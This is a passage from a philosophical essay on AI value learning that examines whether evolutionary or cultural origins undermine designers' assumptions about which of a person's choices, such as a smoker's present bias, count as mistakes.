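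|---|---|---|
| At the start | 68 | 72 |
| On day 9, if nothing has ripened and no crows have come | 95 | 89 |

The bird does best by watching the blackberries first and then switching to the raspberries. Each day brings both due dates closer, but a day without ripe fruit also uses up some of the chance of an early meal. That loss is greater for the blackberries because they are the larger meal. An observer who ignored early ripening would mistake the switch for present bias, because the bird gives up a larger, later meal for a smaller, sooner one.

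Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolved urges suit the average situation, where the right choice maximises survival and so the chance to reproduce. These urges can mislead an animal when the timing is unusual. Pigeons in experiments learned to commit themselves in advance to the patient choice, and people tempted to spend their Christmas savings put them in accounts they cannot easily draw on.

Other evolutionary explanations imply different patterns of impatience. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, assumed that the risk of losing a reward is constant but unknown to the decision maker. A reward that has lasted a long time probably faces a low risk, so it makes sense to discount less steeply between two distant dates than between two near ones. This fits the present bias that Ruggeri and colleagues measured by comparing choices at different delays. But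 it does not explain why someone on a walk changes her mind as she nears a doughnut shop. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that, on Sozou's account, she should become more patient as time passes and the later reward is still there.

The discount rate that selection favours also depends on the kind of risk. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that if risks to survival affect individuals independently, selection favours a constant rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. If the population grew by 1% a year and 2% of its members died, that rate would be 3%. If some risks affect everyone at once, as a drought does, selection favours a higher rate and possibly one that changes with delay. To calculate the ancestral planner, a designer would therefore need to know which risks the ancestors faced.

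Stories about ancestral risks are also easy to adjust to fit the result. Collins, in *Evolution and irrationality*, notes that many experiments on impatience offer nearly certain payments, so the usual risks are absent. To Collins, explaining the subjects' behaviour as a leftover from more dangerous times looks like a "just-so" story.

Suppose the half weight a smoker gives to later harm was best for her ancestors' reproduction. Illness at sixty comes after most people have had their children, so a designer who measured success by reproduction would care little about it and might approve of the half weight. If the smoker herself gives her health at sixty full weight, smoking is still worth −4 to her. Evolution could explain the half weight without showing whether it is part of her values.

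### Inherited or learned

Psychologists disagree about how much of the human ability to judge behaviour is inherited. Much of the research concerns norms, the rules for what a group's members may, must or must not do. Norms matter for reading values because people often use them to decide that someone has acted wrongly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes an influential proposal by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that people have two innate mechanisms for norms. One detects signs of a norm and infers its content. The other stores the norm, identifies when it applies, and motivates people to obey it and punish those who don't. The norms themselves come from the local community. Others compare morality to grammar and argue that children hear too little instruction to learn morality without an innate structure. That structure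 might include a few particular norms, such as one against intentionally causing harm.

Children learn norms very quickly. They sometimes infer a norm after seeing an action once, and they make up norms and teach them to others. They also infer rules that don't exist. In one series of studies, children and adults in the United States and China heard or noticed that a behaviour was common in a group, and then judged members more harshly for behaving differently. This tendency could lead an observer to see someone's smoking as a failure if hardly anyone in his town smokes, but to see nothing to explain if nearly everyone does.

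Shaun Nichols and others argue that children could learn norms quickly without a mechanism specialised for them, using general abilities such as detecting statistical patterns in what people around them do. Heyes's theory combines general learning in early childhood with specialised skills that culture builds later.

In *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) argue that theories of learning also rely on evolved abilities. Reading, for instance, is learned but depends on evolved abilities to recognise objects and process language. Heyes and the evolutionary psychologists she criticises agree that people inherit some abilities and build others from them. They disagree about whether the ability to understand other people's minds is evolved, like language processing, or learned, like reading.

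Nettle and Scott-Phillips add that evolved mechanisms respond to their surroundings, so cultural differences are not by themselves evidence against an evolved mechanism. For example, observers everywhere might inherit the same way of weighing character against circumstances, but reach different conclusions because circumstances constrained the people around them to different degrees as they grew up. But a mechanism flexible enough to produce any pattern would be very hard to test.

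*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions both Joyce's claim that natural selection gave humans a capacity for moral judgement and Street's claim that it strongly shaped the content of their judgements. Joyce relied partly on studies by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, which suggested that American children distinguish moral rules from conventions at about age three. But later research found that Indians treated as moral many rules about food, sex and clothing that Americans treated as conventions. In some studies, children did not draw the distinction until their late teens.

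Against Street, the paper argues that attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed within centuries or even decades, much too fast for natural selection to be the cause. It also finds few norms that are the same everywhere. Nearly every society forbids incest, but societies differ over which relatives the rule covers. Nettle and Scott-Phillips see considerable evidence across cultures that people avoid incest because they become sexually averse to those they grew up with, but the paper reports recent empirical and theoretical challenges to this explanation.

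These doubts concern moral beliefs and apply only partly to how people read motives. Two generations might disagree about whether smoking is shameful but still use the same inherited mechanisms to judge whether a smoker wants to quit.

Another of the paper's objections is that evolutionary models of altruism explain helpful behaviour but reveal little about what motivates it. A woman who feeds her sister's children may love them, fear her relatives' disapproval or follow a habit. Selection depends on what she does and how many descendants result, so it can favour the same policy under any of these motives. A biologist who knew exactly why the behaviour had spread would have much the same trouble inferring her motive as an observer who knew her policy.

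Some AI alignment researchers argue that learning within a lifetime explains people's values better than evolution does. Selection acted on genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns values from experience. According to this argument, someone who already knew a person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings would learn nothing more about her values from her evolutionary history. For example, a smoker's distant ancestors never saw a cigarette. She came to want cigarettes because she smoked every day and the nicotine acted on reward circuits she had inherited.

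The argument also explains why people don't value reproductive success as such. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could value it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that human goals differ from evolution's. But evolution still matters, because selection produced the learning process and reward circuits assumed in the argument. For example, a creature that felt nothing from nicotine could pass the same kiosk every morning without learning to want anything sold there.

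### Accidents of history or common solutions

Yudkowsky and Soares think that human values depend heavily on accidents of primate history, so another intelligent species might not have developed similar ones. They trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love to human mating patterns. In their view, these feelings and love of family blurred into a general kindness because humans needed to cooperate before they could reason explicitly about alliances. Aliens who became good at mathematics first might instead have evolved to help each other according to exact degrees of relatedness, without any goodwill towards others.

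A standard result in evolutionary biology, Hamilton's rule, shows what such aliens would be calculating. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × B > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely related they are. For a full sister, with r = ½, the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For a first cousin, with r = ⅛, it has to be more than eight times the cost. For a stranger, r is about zero, so the rule gives no reason to help. A species that lived in colonies of close relatives, as ants do, might cooperate on a large scale without any wider sense of friendship.

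Yudkowsky and Soares think that accidents of culture further shaped human values. They think the Christian belief that God made all human beings played an important role in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every course of history would have led humanity to the same moral conclusion. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about anyone outside their own species. The history of slavery's end can show that a religious idea helped, but with only one human history to examine, it is hard to tell whether another idea could have had the same effect.

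Arguments for convergence start from problems that any social species would face. Its members can often gain by cooperating, and each can gain even more by letting others do the work. In mathematical models, a strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other party's last move tends to do well. Punishing those who don't contribute can also keep cooperation going in large groups. An intelligent species might discover such solutions without evolving an instinct for them. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* suggests that a rule against harming others indiscriminately might arise this way. It compares the rule to covering one's head in the sun, which people may do everywhere without having evolved to do it.

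However, these models support convergence on having norms much more than convergence on particular norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can in theory stabilise any norm, even a costly and harmful one. Two species could therefore both enforce their norms strictly but share almost none of them.

Species might converge more in the assumptions they use to read values than in the values themselves. An animal that lives among rivals benefits from predicting them quickly and from little evidence. It can't use the indifferent planner, because that planner already contains the rival's entire policy, which the animal doesn't know. It needs a simpler assumption, such as that the rival usually takes the better option. Selection for prediction could therefore lead many species to assume something like noisy rationality.

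Selection for prediction would not settle whether the smoker's half weight is an error, because observers would predict the same purchases either way. If evolution did shape that judgement, it probably acted through what observers do with it, such as whether they help the smoker, blame her or trust her promises. How useful these responses are depends on how a species lives, so this part of the assumption is more likely to vary between species.

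### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Psychologists often look for two signs that a trait evolved: people everywhere have it, and it develops at about the same age. Neither sign is enough by itself, since every society might teach the same skill or find the same solution. A better test would study children who are taught differently from most, such as those in the western Pacific societies where parents discourage talk about other people's thoughts. If these children began to judge actions by the reasons behind them at the same age as children elsewhere, the ability would probably depend little on such talk. If they began much later, that would support Heyes's view.

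Pigeons and starlings also become more impatient as a reward gets closer, according to studies that Dasgupta and Maskin cite, so present bias can arise without a human upbringing.

To test whether evolved values converge, researchers would need to compare species that became social independently. Chimpanzees are less useful for this because any values they share with humans might come from a common ancestor. Dogs and their relatives are more distantly related to us, and some researchers think their play-fighting follows rules that prevent real violence. Others doubt that animals follow rules at all, rather than just behaving in ways that happen to fit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little evidence that chimpanzees punish wrongs done to others, though many researchers consider such punishment important for human norms.

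A more direct test for the smoker's case would be to ask children in several societies whether a person who abandons her own plan has made a mistake. If young children gave the same answer everywhere, even where adults disagreed, that would suggest that people inherit the assumption and upbringing later changes it. If their answers resembled those of the adults around them from the start, and changed when children moved to another society early in life, that would suggest that children learn the assumption.

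## Whether a contingent origin discredits an assumption

Suppose researchers ran these tests and found that children learn from adults to see an abandoned plan as a mistake. A designer who treats the smoker's half weight as an error would then know where she got that assumption, but she would still have to decide whether to keep relying on it. Philosophers have argued about similar discoveries for moral, religious and even philosophical beliefs.

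### The argument and the pill

A debunking argument against a normative assumption has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection or upbringing caused people to hold the assumption.
2. That cause does not track the truth about what people value.
3. Therefore, the assumption is unjustified.

A cause tracks the truth if it tends to produce a belief when the belief is true and not when it is false. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* calls the first premise causal and the second epistemic.

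Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the argument with a thought experiment inspired by Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that your belief is false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in north-western Australia. But you can no longer rely on your conviction, because the pill would have produced it wherever baobabs grew. Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without providing evidence against it. A botanical survey that found no baobabs in Australia would provide such evidence.

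If the designer learned that a pill had made her believe that impatience is a mistake, she would lose her support for it in the same way. You could find new support for your belief about baobabs by looking them up in an atlas, but she could watch the smoker for years without finding out whether the half weight was an error.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) made an argument of this kind against realism about value. Realists, in her sense, believe that some truths about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, are stance-independent, meaning that they would hold whatever attitudes anyone had, including attitudes reached after careful reflection.

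She starts from the claim, which other philosophers doubt, that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. She thinks the influence was indirect. Selection favoured unreflective tendencies, such as feeling that a threat to one's child calls for a response, and these tendencies then shaped people's considered judgements. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that killing another man's children was called for.

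Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, Street argues, people are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. A few might arrive by luck, but most would end up somewhere else. Realists might answer that people can correct their value judgements by reflecting on them. Street replies that this means relying on other value judgements, which selection also influenced, and she likens it to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

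Realists may instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths about value. This is a scientific explanation, and Street thinks there is a better one. On her account, the belief that one should return a favour linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface, so it would have helped ancestors survive and reproduce whether or not it was true. This explanation does not require independent truths about value, and it makes clear how the belief helped. It also covers beliefs that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment, which realists can hardly explain by its truth.

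Street concludes that truths about value depend on people's attitudes. On one such view, a person has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. Natural selection gave her many of the attitudes she starts from, so it is no coincidence that her judgements often match the truth. She can still be mistaken, because a judgement she makes now may not survive reflection.

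Street's case against tracking is weaker when the belief is about what another person wants. She points out that a creature can't run into or fall over a purely normative truth. But creatures do meet rivals, so selection could have favoured ancestors who recognised what others wanted. Parents and neighbours also correct a child who misreads people, at least when the misreading leads to a wrong prediction.

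Neither process could correct a misreading that led to the right predictions, such as a mistaken view of the half weight. The epistemic premise is therefore most plausible for the normative part of an assumption.

### Third factors and the charge of proving too much

Street thinks realists who see a relation between selection and truth have to say that selection tracked the truth. Some realists, including David Enoch, instead offer a third-factor explanation, in which one thing explains both why people believe something and why it is true. For example, selection favours creatures that pursue survival, so it leads them to think survival is good. If survival is good, they are right, even though selection never responded to its goodness. One objection is that this explanation starts by assuming that survival is good, which selection would have led people to assume anyway. Realists can answer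 that everyone has to start from some beliefs, including people who make debunking arguments.

A third-factor explanation of beliefs about wants need not assume anything about what is good. If a host judges whether his guest wants cake by imagining himself in her place, the brain design they share makes her want it and also makes him think she does. So his belief could be reliable even if selection never favoured accuracy about guests.

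The same explanation could account for the smoker's craving. It might also account for her wish to quit when she is at home, since an observer who isn't craving a cigarette may see the matter much as she does then. But it doesn't show whether to trust her view at home or her view at the kiosk.

A realist might also suggest that the ability to recognise truths about value arose as a by-product of some other ability, as the ability to do astrophysics did. Street replies that such a specialised ability is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. If it grew out of a more basic ability to recognise value, realists would have to explain that ability too.

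Other critics object that debunking arguments would discredit too many beliefs. Joyce thinks people evolved a moral sense because seeing cooperation as a duty helped them resist short-term temptations. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* replies that ancestors faced similar temptations when they needed to build shelters or store food. By Joyce's reasoning, they would also have evolved beliefs about what is prudent and what the evidence supports. But a debunking argument relies on beliefs about what the evidence supports. If an evolved origin made those beliefs unjustified too, nobody would have a reason to accept the argument.

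Street thinks her dilemma also extends to reasons for belief. This is less of a problem for her than it would be for Joyce, because she concludes that reasons depend on people's attitudes, while he concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified.

The extension to prudence matters for value learning because one of the paper's examples, the thought that one really shouldn't have another piece of pie, is close to the assumption that the smoker's half weight is an error. If people have this thought because it helped their ancestors resist temptation, it could have helped them whether or not giving in was a mistake by their own values. The paper's objection to Joyce could therefore also be the first step of a debunking argument against treating present bias as an error. That argument would still need evidence that the thought evolved in this way, which the paper doesn't provide because it is only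 meant to show what Joyce's reasoning implies.

### Believing it because of where one grew up

Street says that her dilemma would apply to any cause that shaped people's values extensively enough, not just evolution, provided that scientists could explain those values better without assuming they are true. Upbringing might be such a cause for someone who learned nearly all her values in one community.

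Philosophers who write about upbringing often start with a smaller example, G. A. Cohen's choice of Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. (An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, and a synthetic one is true because of how the world is.) Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since that was no reason to think it sound.

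Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. For example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have influenced her beliefs about gay rights, but it has no bearing on their truth. The same fact is relevant to the truth of beliefs about where she was born.

One reply is that every belief has a cause. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also good evidence for it. A belief is therefore not defective just because it has a cause. Vavova adds that every belief reflects some irrelevant influence, so if all such influences discredited beliefs, nobody would be justified in believing anything.

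The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people could ignore these influences. In his view, someone who has good reasons for a belief still has them after she learns how her upbringing shaped it, and she can count herself lucky that she was inclined towards a belief those reasons support. Vavova thinks this can't be right, because a person who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, just as she should if she read in an old atlas that the capital is Augusta.

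Others reply that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable. Two designers could then disagree about the half weight without either being irrational. Vavova answers that each could still have violated her own standards of reasoning, and that learning about an influence can be evidence that she did. Miriam Schoenfield understands Cohen's case this way.

On Vavova's view, learning that an irrelevant influence shaped a belief undermines the belief only when it is evidence of error. The observer who saw the wedding guest accept a cigarette from his father-in-law thought that a man who didn't want it would probably refuse. If she learns that hardly anyone refuses a father-in-law where the wedding is taking place, she has evidence of error. Her upbringing gave her an estimate that was probably accurate at home but is wrong there, and she can correct it by finding out how often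 guests refuse.

If a designer learns that she regards impatience as a mistake because she grew up in Stockholm, she has learned much less. She still doesn't know whether people in Stockholm are wrong about impatience or, if they are, whether they judge it too harshly or too leniently.

She may also know that she would have thought otherwise if she had grown up in Buenos Aires. Vavova reports White's argument that irrelevant influences are troubling only because of other things that come with them, such as disagreement. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar proposal about the unease people feel when they find that a belief depends on arbitrary features of their background. He thinks that any reason this discovery gives them to doubt the belief comes from disagreement. He acknowledges that some cases apparently involve no disagreement,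 and that his proposal may seem to make the influence itself unimportant, but he argues that it can accommodate both difficulties.

Natural selection may have given some assumptions to everyone, and the lack of disagreement would not make them better supported. If everyone in the world had taken the baobab pill, nobody would dispute that baobabs are native to Australia, but the belief would be no better supported. Counting only actual disagreement would therefore be a mistake, because it would make an assumption that all humans share seem safer than one that varies between Stockholm and Buenos Aires. Counting possible disagreement as well would cast doubt on every assumption, since one can imagine a creature that disagrees with anything.

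Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief worries someone but doesn't justify her in giving up the belief. He argues that she can still have a reason to act on the worry. The designer could, for instance, consult people who grew up elsewhere before building a system that treats the half weight as an error.

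### Assumptions as definitions

Armstrong's view of normative assumptions seems to avoid this argument. Since nobody can deduce them from observation, he regards them as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a way of discovering it. They are therefore neither correct nor incorrect in themselves. People can only use their own judgement to decide whether an assumption gives a good definition, and he thought the assumption about regret gives a partly satisfactory one.

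If he is right, the epistemic premise fails, because there is no truth about which selection or upbringing could mislead us. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette. People's attitudes make it correct to put forks on the left, so it would be odd to object that people believe forks go there only because of their culture's history.

The origin of an assumption can still matter on this view, because people judge a definition by some standard, and that standard has an origin too. Armstrong's own warning about a system that minimises regret implies a view about what a definition should achieve. Designers with different upbringings could approve of different definitions, and a cigarette could be worth −4 to the smoker under one and +1 under the other.

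Street discusses two communities whose different attitudes fix different meanings for the word "good". She says they would be talking past each other, and neither could properly accuse the other of a mistake. The two designers would likewise mean different things by "reward function". But only one of their assistants will be ordering for the smoker, and she could reasonably ask why it should use a definition she had no part in choosing.

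One reader commented that Armstrong seems to assume moral anti-realism, and that a realist could explain the same points equally well. The reader is right that the argument has a gap, because there can be a fact about something even if observation can't establish it. Nobody can now find out what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, but there is still a fact about whether he ate fish. Armstrong also needs the premise that only people's judgements about what counts as a good definition make one decomposition right. Someone could reject that premise without being a moral realist, because what a person wants might be a fact of psychology.

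### If there is a fact about what someone values

Street discusses one account of such a fact, from the philosopher Peter Railton. On this account, what is good for a person is roughly what she would want herself to want if she had full information. If a fully informed Ann would want herself to want a long life, a long life is good for her. If her attitudes changed enough, it would stop being good for her. Street counts this view as anti-realist because it makes Ann's good depend on her attitudes, so it escapes the dilemma.

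But Ann's good does not depend on the attitudes of the people observing her. Suppose an observer assumes that everyone wants a long life, but Ann would not want one even if she were fully informed. He is wrong about her, and he may assume this only because he grew up among people who do want long lives. A debunking argument can therefore apply to what observers assume about a person even if all value depends on somebody's attitudes.

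Street's account of pain has the same structure. She argues that a pain is bad for someone because that person minds it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. An observer who insisted that the sensation was still bad for such a patient would be mistaken, even if he would have minded it himself.

The force of a debunking argument about the half weight depends on what settles whether it is an error:

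| What settles whether the half weight is an error | Can an observer be wrong about it? | Does it matter where his assumption came from? |
|---|---|---|
| The observer's own definition | Only by misapplying the definition | Only as a reason to reconsider the definition |
| What the smoker would want herself to want with full information | Yes | Yes, if he would have made the assumption whatever smokers like her would want |
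| A standard that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are | Yes | Yes, and Street's dilemma applies |

Suppose the smoker, if fully informed about illness, addiction and withdrawal, would want herself to give later harm its full weight. On Railton's account, giving it half weight is then an error. The designer could look for evidence of this, for example in what smokers want after they learn about the risks in detail. The designer would still need normative assumptions to interpret what smokers said, but on his account those assumptions could be true or false.

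### How far a debunking argument reaches

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments mean for giving AI systems appropriate values. They distinguish local arguments, which target particular values such as egoism, retribution or favouring one's own species, from global ones, which target every value in a domain such as morality. On the most ambitious argument they consider, people's values are deeply, universally and irremediably mistaken. Designers could not avoid this problem by telling a system to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction would itself be a value judgement.

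Dale and Saad think global arguments pose the clearest threat but are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what one believes. A global argument against normative assumptions would have the same weakness, because it would imply that nobody is justified in thinking that a child who pulls her hand from a flame wanted the pain to stop. An argument against only the assumption that present bias is an error would be much easier to accept.

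Local arguments can still leave important gaps in people's moral views. For example, if one such argument debunked the belief that humans matter more than other beings, people might need a new view of how the interests of humans and AI systems compare.

Some debunking arguments leave room for designers to try to correct the debunked values. If designers can't correct them, Dale and Saad suggest that they could rely on other values, use the system only where the debunked values don't matter, or follow a principle for acting under uncertainty. A designer who doubted her view of impatience could let the assistant order washing powder but leave the smoker to buy cigarettes herself.

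Arguments also differ in how serious an error they suggest. People's moral beliefs might be slightly inaccurate, so that a system following them would produce tolerable results, or wrong in ways that would make the results catastrophic. Errors in normative assumptions vary in the same way. A wrong temperature may change only the size of the smoker's reward, while a wrong view of the half weight changes the reward's sign. Knowing that upbringing caused both assumptions would not show which, if either, was mistaken.

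Dale and Saad argue that the view that morality depends on attitudes is also open to debunking. The view itself is not usually supposed to be true because of anyone's attitudes, so a debunker can ask whether evolution distorted people's thinking about it too. Some versions also try to preserve ordinary talk of moral truth and moral progress, and their defenders have to explain why the usual debunking arguments don't then apply to them as well. Even if such a view made AI systems easier to design, that would not be a good reason to believe it.

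On these views, facts about evolution can even count directly against a moral claim. Dale and Saad suppose that moral truths are whatever people's attitudes would settle on after fully informed reflection. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but facts about evolution mean that this reflection would eliminate the belief, then evidence for those facts is evidence that the belief is false.

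Armstrong's view could have the same consequence if a good definition is one that people would still approve of after learning where their approval came from. Suppose they would stop calling the half weight an error if they learned that this judgement only helped their ancestors store food for the winter. Evidence for that origin would then count against the definition.

### Debunking and the choice of target

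The effect of a debunking argument also depends on what the system is supposed to follow. Dale and Saad call a target psychological if someone could specify it in purely descriptive psychological terms, such as what people want or would want with full information. Debunking arguments matter for such a target if people want systems to take them into account or to defer to experts who do.

Dale and Saad say that following human preferences seems relatively straightforward, because social scientists have established methods for measuring them. But those methods also rely on assumptions about which choices are mistakes. A debunking argument could therefore affect a psychological target earlier, when the system works out what the preferences are.

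A procedural target is whatever a chosen procedure produces, such as the result of a referendum. A debunking argument could change how people vote, whose preferences should count, which procedure is fair or which results are acceptable. In one of Dale and Saad's examples, people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors. The bias does not reflect any truth about the moral standing of digital minds, so excluding those minds' preferences from the procedure may be unjustified. In a referendum on whether assistants should treat impatience as an error, the result could likewise depend heavily on how patient the voters' parents were.

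Designers specify a normative target in moral terms, for instance as benefiting all sentient beings or doing whatever the true moral theory recommends. Debunking arguments could eliminate some of these targets or change how much weight each deserves. They could also add others, because people who become less confident in their own moral views may have to take seriously some views they had dismissed. To benefit the smoker, a system with such a target would probably still need to know what she values.

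### Lower confidence without a replacement

Suppose the designer is 90% sure that the half weight is an error, and then learns that her upbringing would have made her equally sure even if it were not an error. If she has no other evidence and no prior leaning either way, her confidence should fall to 50%.

What the designer's assistant should then do depends on how people ought to act when they are unsure about values. According to Dale and Saad, philosophers often treat as the default the view that people should weigh moral possibilities by their probability, as they would weigh the chance of rain. Buying a cigarette gives the smoker a loss of 4 if the half weight is an error, and withholding it gives her a loss of 1 if it is not. If the designer is 90% confident that the half weight is an error, buying has an expected loss of 3.6 and withholding 0.1. At 50%, the figures are 2 and 0.5. Withholding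 remains better until her confidence falls below 20%, so she could accept the debunking argument and leave the assistant as it was. The calculation assumes that a unit of loss means the same on both readings of the smoker, and Dale and Saad note that such comparisons are a difficulty for the view.

Under a rival view called My Favorite Theory, people should act on the theory they find most probable. The assistant would keep withholding cigarettes until the designer's confidence fell below 50%, then start buying them, even though at 40% buying would have an expected loss of 1.6, against 0.6 for withholding. Externalists hold that what people should do doesn't depend on their evidence, so debunking an assumption would not change which assumption the system ought to use. Dale and Saad object that both views can be insensitive to how much is at stake.

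Even an unsound debunking argument can affect what an engineer should do. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly supports the most ambitious debunking argument. They think she should not simply align the system with those values.

At most, then, undercutting an assumption lowers the designer's confidence in it without giving her a better one. Someone who learns about the baobab pill still has to find out where baobabs grow. If the designer stops believing that the half weight is an error, she can't conclude that it is part of the smoker's values, because growing up in a less patient country could have led her to believe that in the same way. She still needs some assumption, because the assistant will either order the cigarettes or not.

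## Standards for judging the assumptions

A designer who has lost confidence in her view of the half weight needs a standard for choosing between that view and its rivals. But she also has to choose the standard, and that choice could depend on her upbringing or on human evolution, just as her view did. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion.

### The problem of the criterion

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes the problem as two questions, which propositions are true and how we can tell. Nobody seems able to answer either question without first answering the other. The designer needs a standard to tell which of the smoker's choices are mistakes. To test a standard, she would check whether it picks out the real mistakes, but she can't identify those without a standard.

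In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus described five "modes", or patterns of argument that lead people to suspend judgement. One starts from disagreements that neither ordinary people nor philosophers can settle, and three others block the ways of settling them. Suppose the designer claims that the half weight is an error because the smoker calls it one when she is calm. A sceptic asks why the smoker's calm judgements should count for more than her judgements at the kiosk. The designer can give a reason, but the sceptic will ask for a reason for that, and so on without end. The designer can argue in a circle, saying that calm people are good judges because they recognise that the half weight is an error. Or she can stop and assume that calm judgements are better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody can keep producing new reasons for ever,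 so the designer will end up repeating herself or giving no reason.

Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, argues that modern relativists, who hold that knowledge depends on the standards of a culture, rely on much the same argument. He also quotes Sextus's remark that people who disagree about how a thing looks are parties to the dispute, so none of them can judge it. By this reasoning, a designer from Stockholm could not judge a dispute between Stockholm and Buenos Aires about impatience. Sextus made the same point about humans and animals, which implies that no human could judge a dispute between humans and a species that had evolved different assumptions.

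Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher who did most to revive the problem of the criterion in the twentieth century, saw three possible responses. A particularist starts with cases she takes to be clear and derives a standard from them. A methodist starts with a standard and uses it to judge the cases. A sceptic says that we need a standard to judge the cases and need judged cases to find a standard, so we can do neither. Chisholm thought that each response assumes something the others deny. He preferred particularism because it allows inquiry to make progress, and Sankey thinks it could also answer relativism.

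A particularist designer could start with a clear case, such as a child who pulls her hand from a flame, and reject any standard that implies the child did not want the pain to stop. This would rule out the indifferent planner and planners that reverse everyone's values. But the half weight is not a clear case, so the designer would have to judge it by generalising from clearer ones, and people from different places may disagree about which cases are clear.

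Predictive success and simplicity, two standards that scientists use elsewhere, are not enough on their own to judge these assumptions. Predictive success can't show whether the smoker's half weight is an error or part of her values, because she buys the same packets either way. Simplicity doesn't rule out bad explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd explanations of her behaviour are among the simplest and that reversing her values adds almost no complexity.

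Nicholas Rescher suggested trying a standard out and seeing whether it serves its purpose. A standard for what counts as a mistake is meant to help the assistant serve the smoker's values, so the designer could only tell whether it had worked if she already knew those values.

### Agreement among people

The designer might ask many people whether a smoker who gives later harm half the weight of immediate harm is making a mistake, and adopt the majority's answer. Agreement is strong evidence only if people reach their answers independently. If there is a right answer and each of 101 people has an independent 60% chance of giving it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all take their answer from one source, such as a schoolbook, that has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time, however many people the designer asks.

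Asking people in many cultures helps because they had different upbringings. If people in Los Angeles, Yasawa and rural Madagascar all called the half weight an error, the customs of any one place could not explain their agreement. Their common evolution still might, in which case the designer could not treat their answers as independent evidence.

If the answers differ, she has to decide how to count them. For example, 60% of people might call the half weight an error in a country of 100 million, and 30% might in each of two countries of 10 million. If she counts people, 66 million out of 120 million, or 55%, call it an error. If she counts countries, the majority view in two out of three is that it is not an error. Someone from one of the small countries may reasonably object to the first count, and someone from the large country to the second.

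### Local rules and shared rules

As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts, C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* that cultures everywhere had recognised much the same objective morality, which he called the Tao. Lewis collected quotations from many traditions to illustrate this, not to prove it.

Some writers distinguish thin morality, the rules that hold across cultures, from thick morality, the much fuller set of rules and ideals that belongs to a particular culture. A thin rule might be that nobody should hurt people without a reason. A thick morality also covers what counts as a reason, who may give orders to whom, and whether a woman should smoke in front of her father-in-law.

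These rules are hard to tell apart from inside a culture, because both kinds feel binding and neighbours punish people in much the same way for breaking either. Someone from Los Angeles who relied only on her own reactions would probably find self-defence and an honest mistake equally obvious excuses, although people in Yasawa gave an honest mistake much less weight.

She could learn the difference by studying other societies, but she would interpret them with her own assumptions. If people in another town apologised whenever they lit a cigarette, she would have to decide whether they meant it before concluding that they also regard smoking as a lapse.

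A designer who knew which rules people share would still not know which ones are important. A shared rule may just be left over from common ancestry, and a local one may matter a great deal to those who live by it. For example, a smoker who gives up cigarettes during the day in Ramadan may value the fast more than anything else she does that month, although most of the world does not keep it. An AI assistant should learn local values like hers, but it risks also judging her by its designer's local idea of what counts as a mistake.

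### The person's own answers

The smoker may seem the best judge of her own mistakes, so the designer could ask whether she regards last night's cigarette as a lapse, and then whether she trusts that answer. If she says yes to both, the half weight is an error and a cigarette is worth −4 to her. If she says she has always lived for the present and is glad of it, a cigarette is worth +1.

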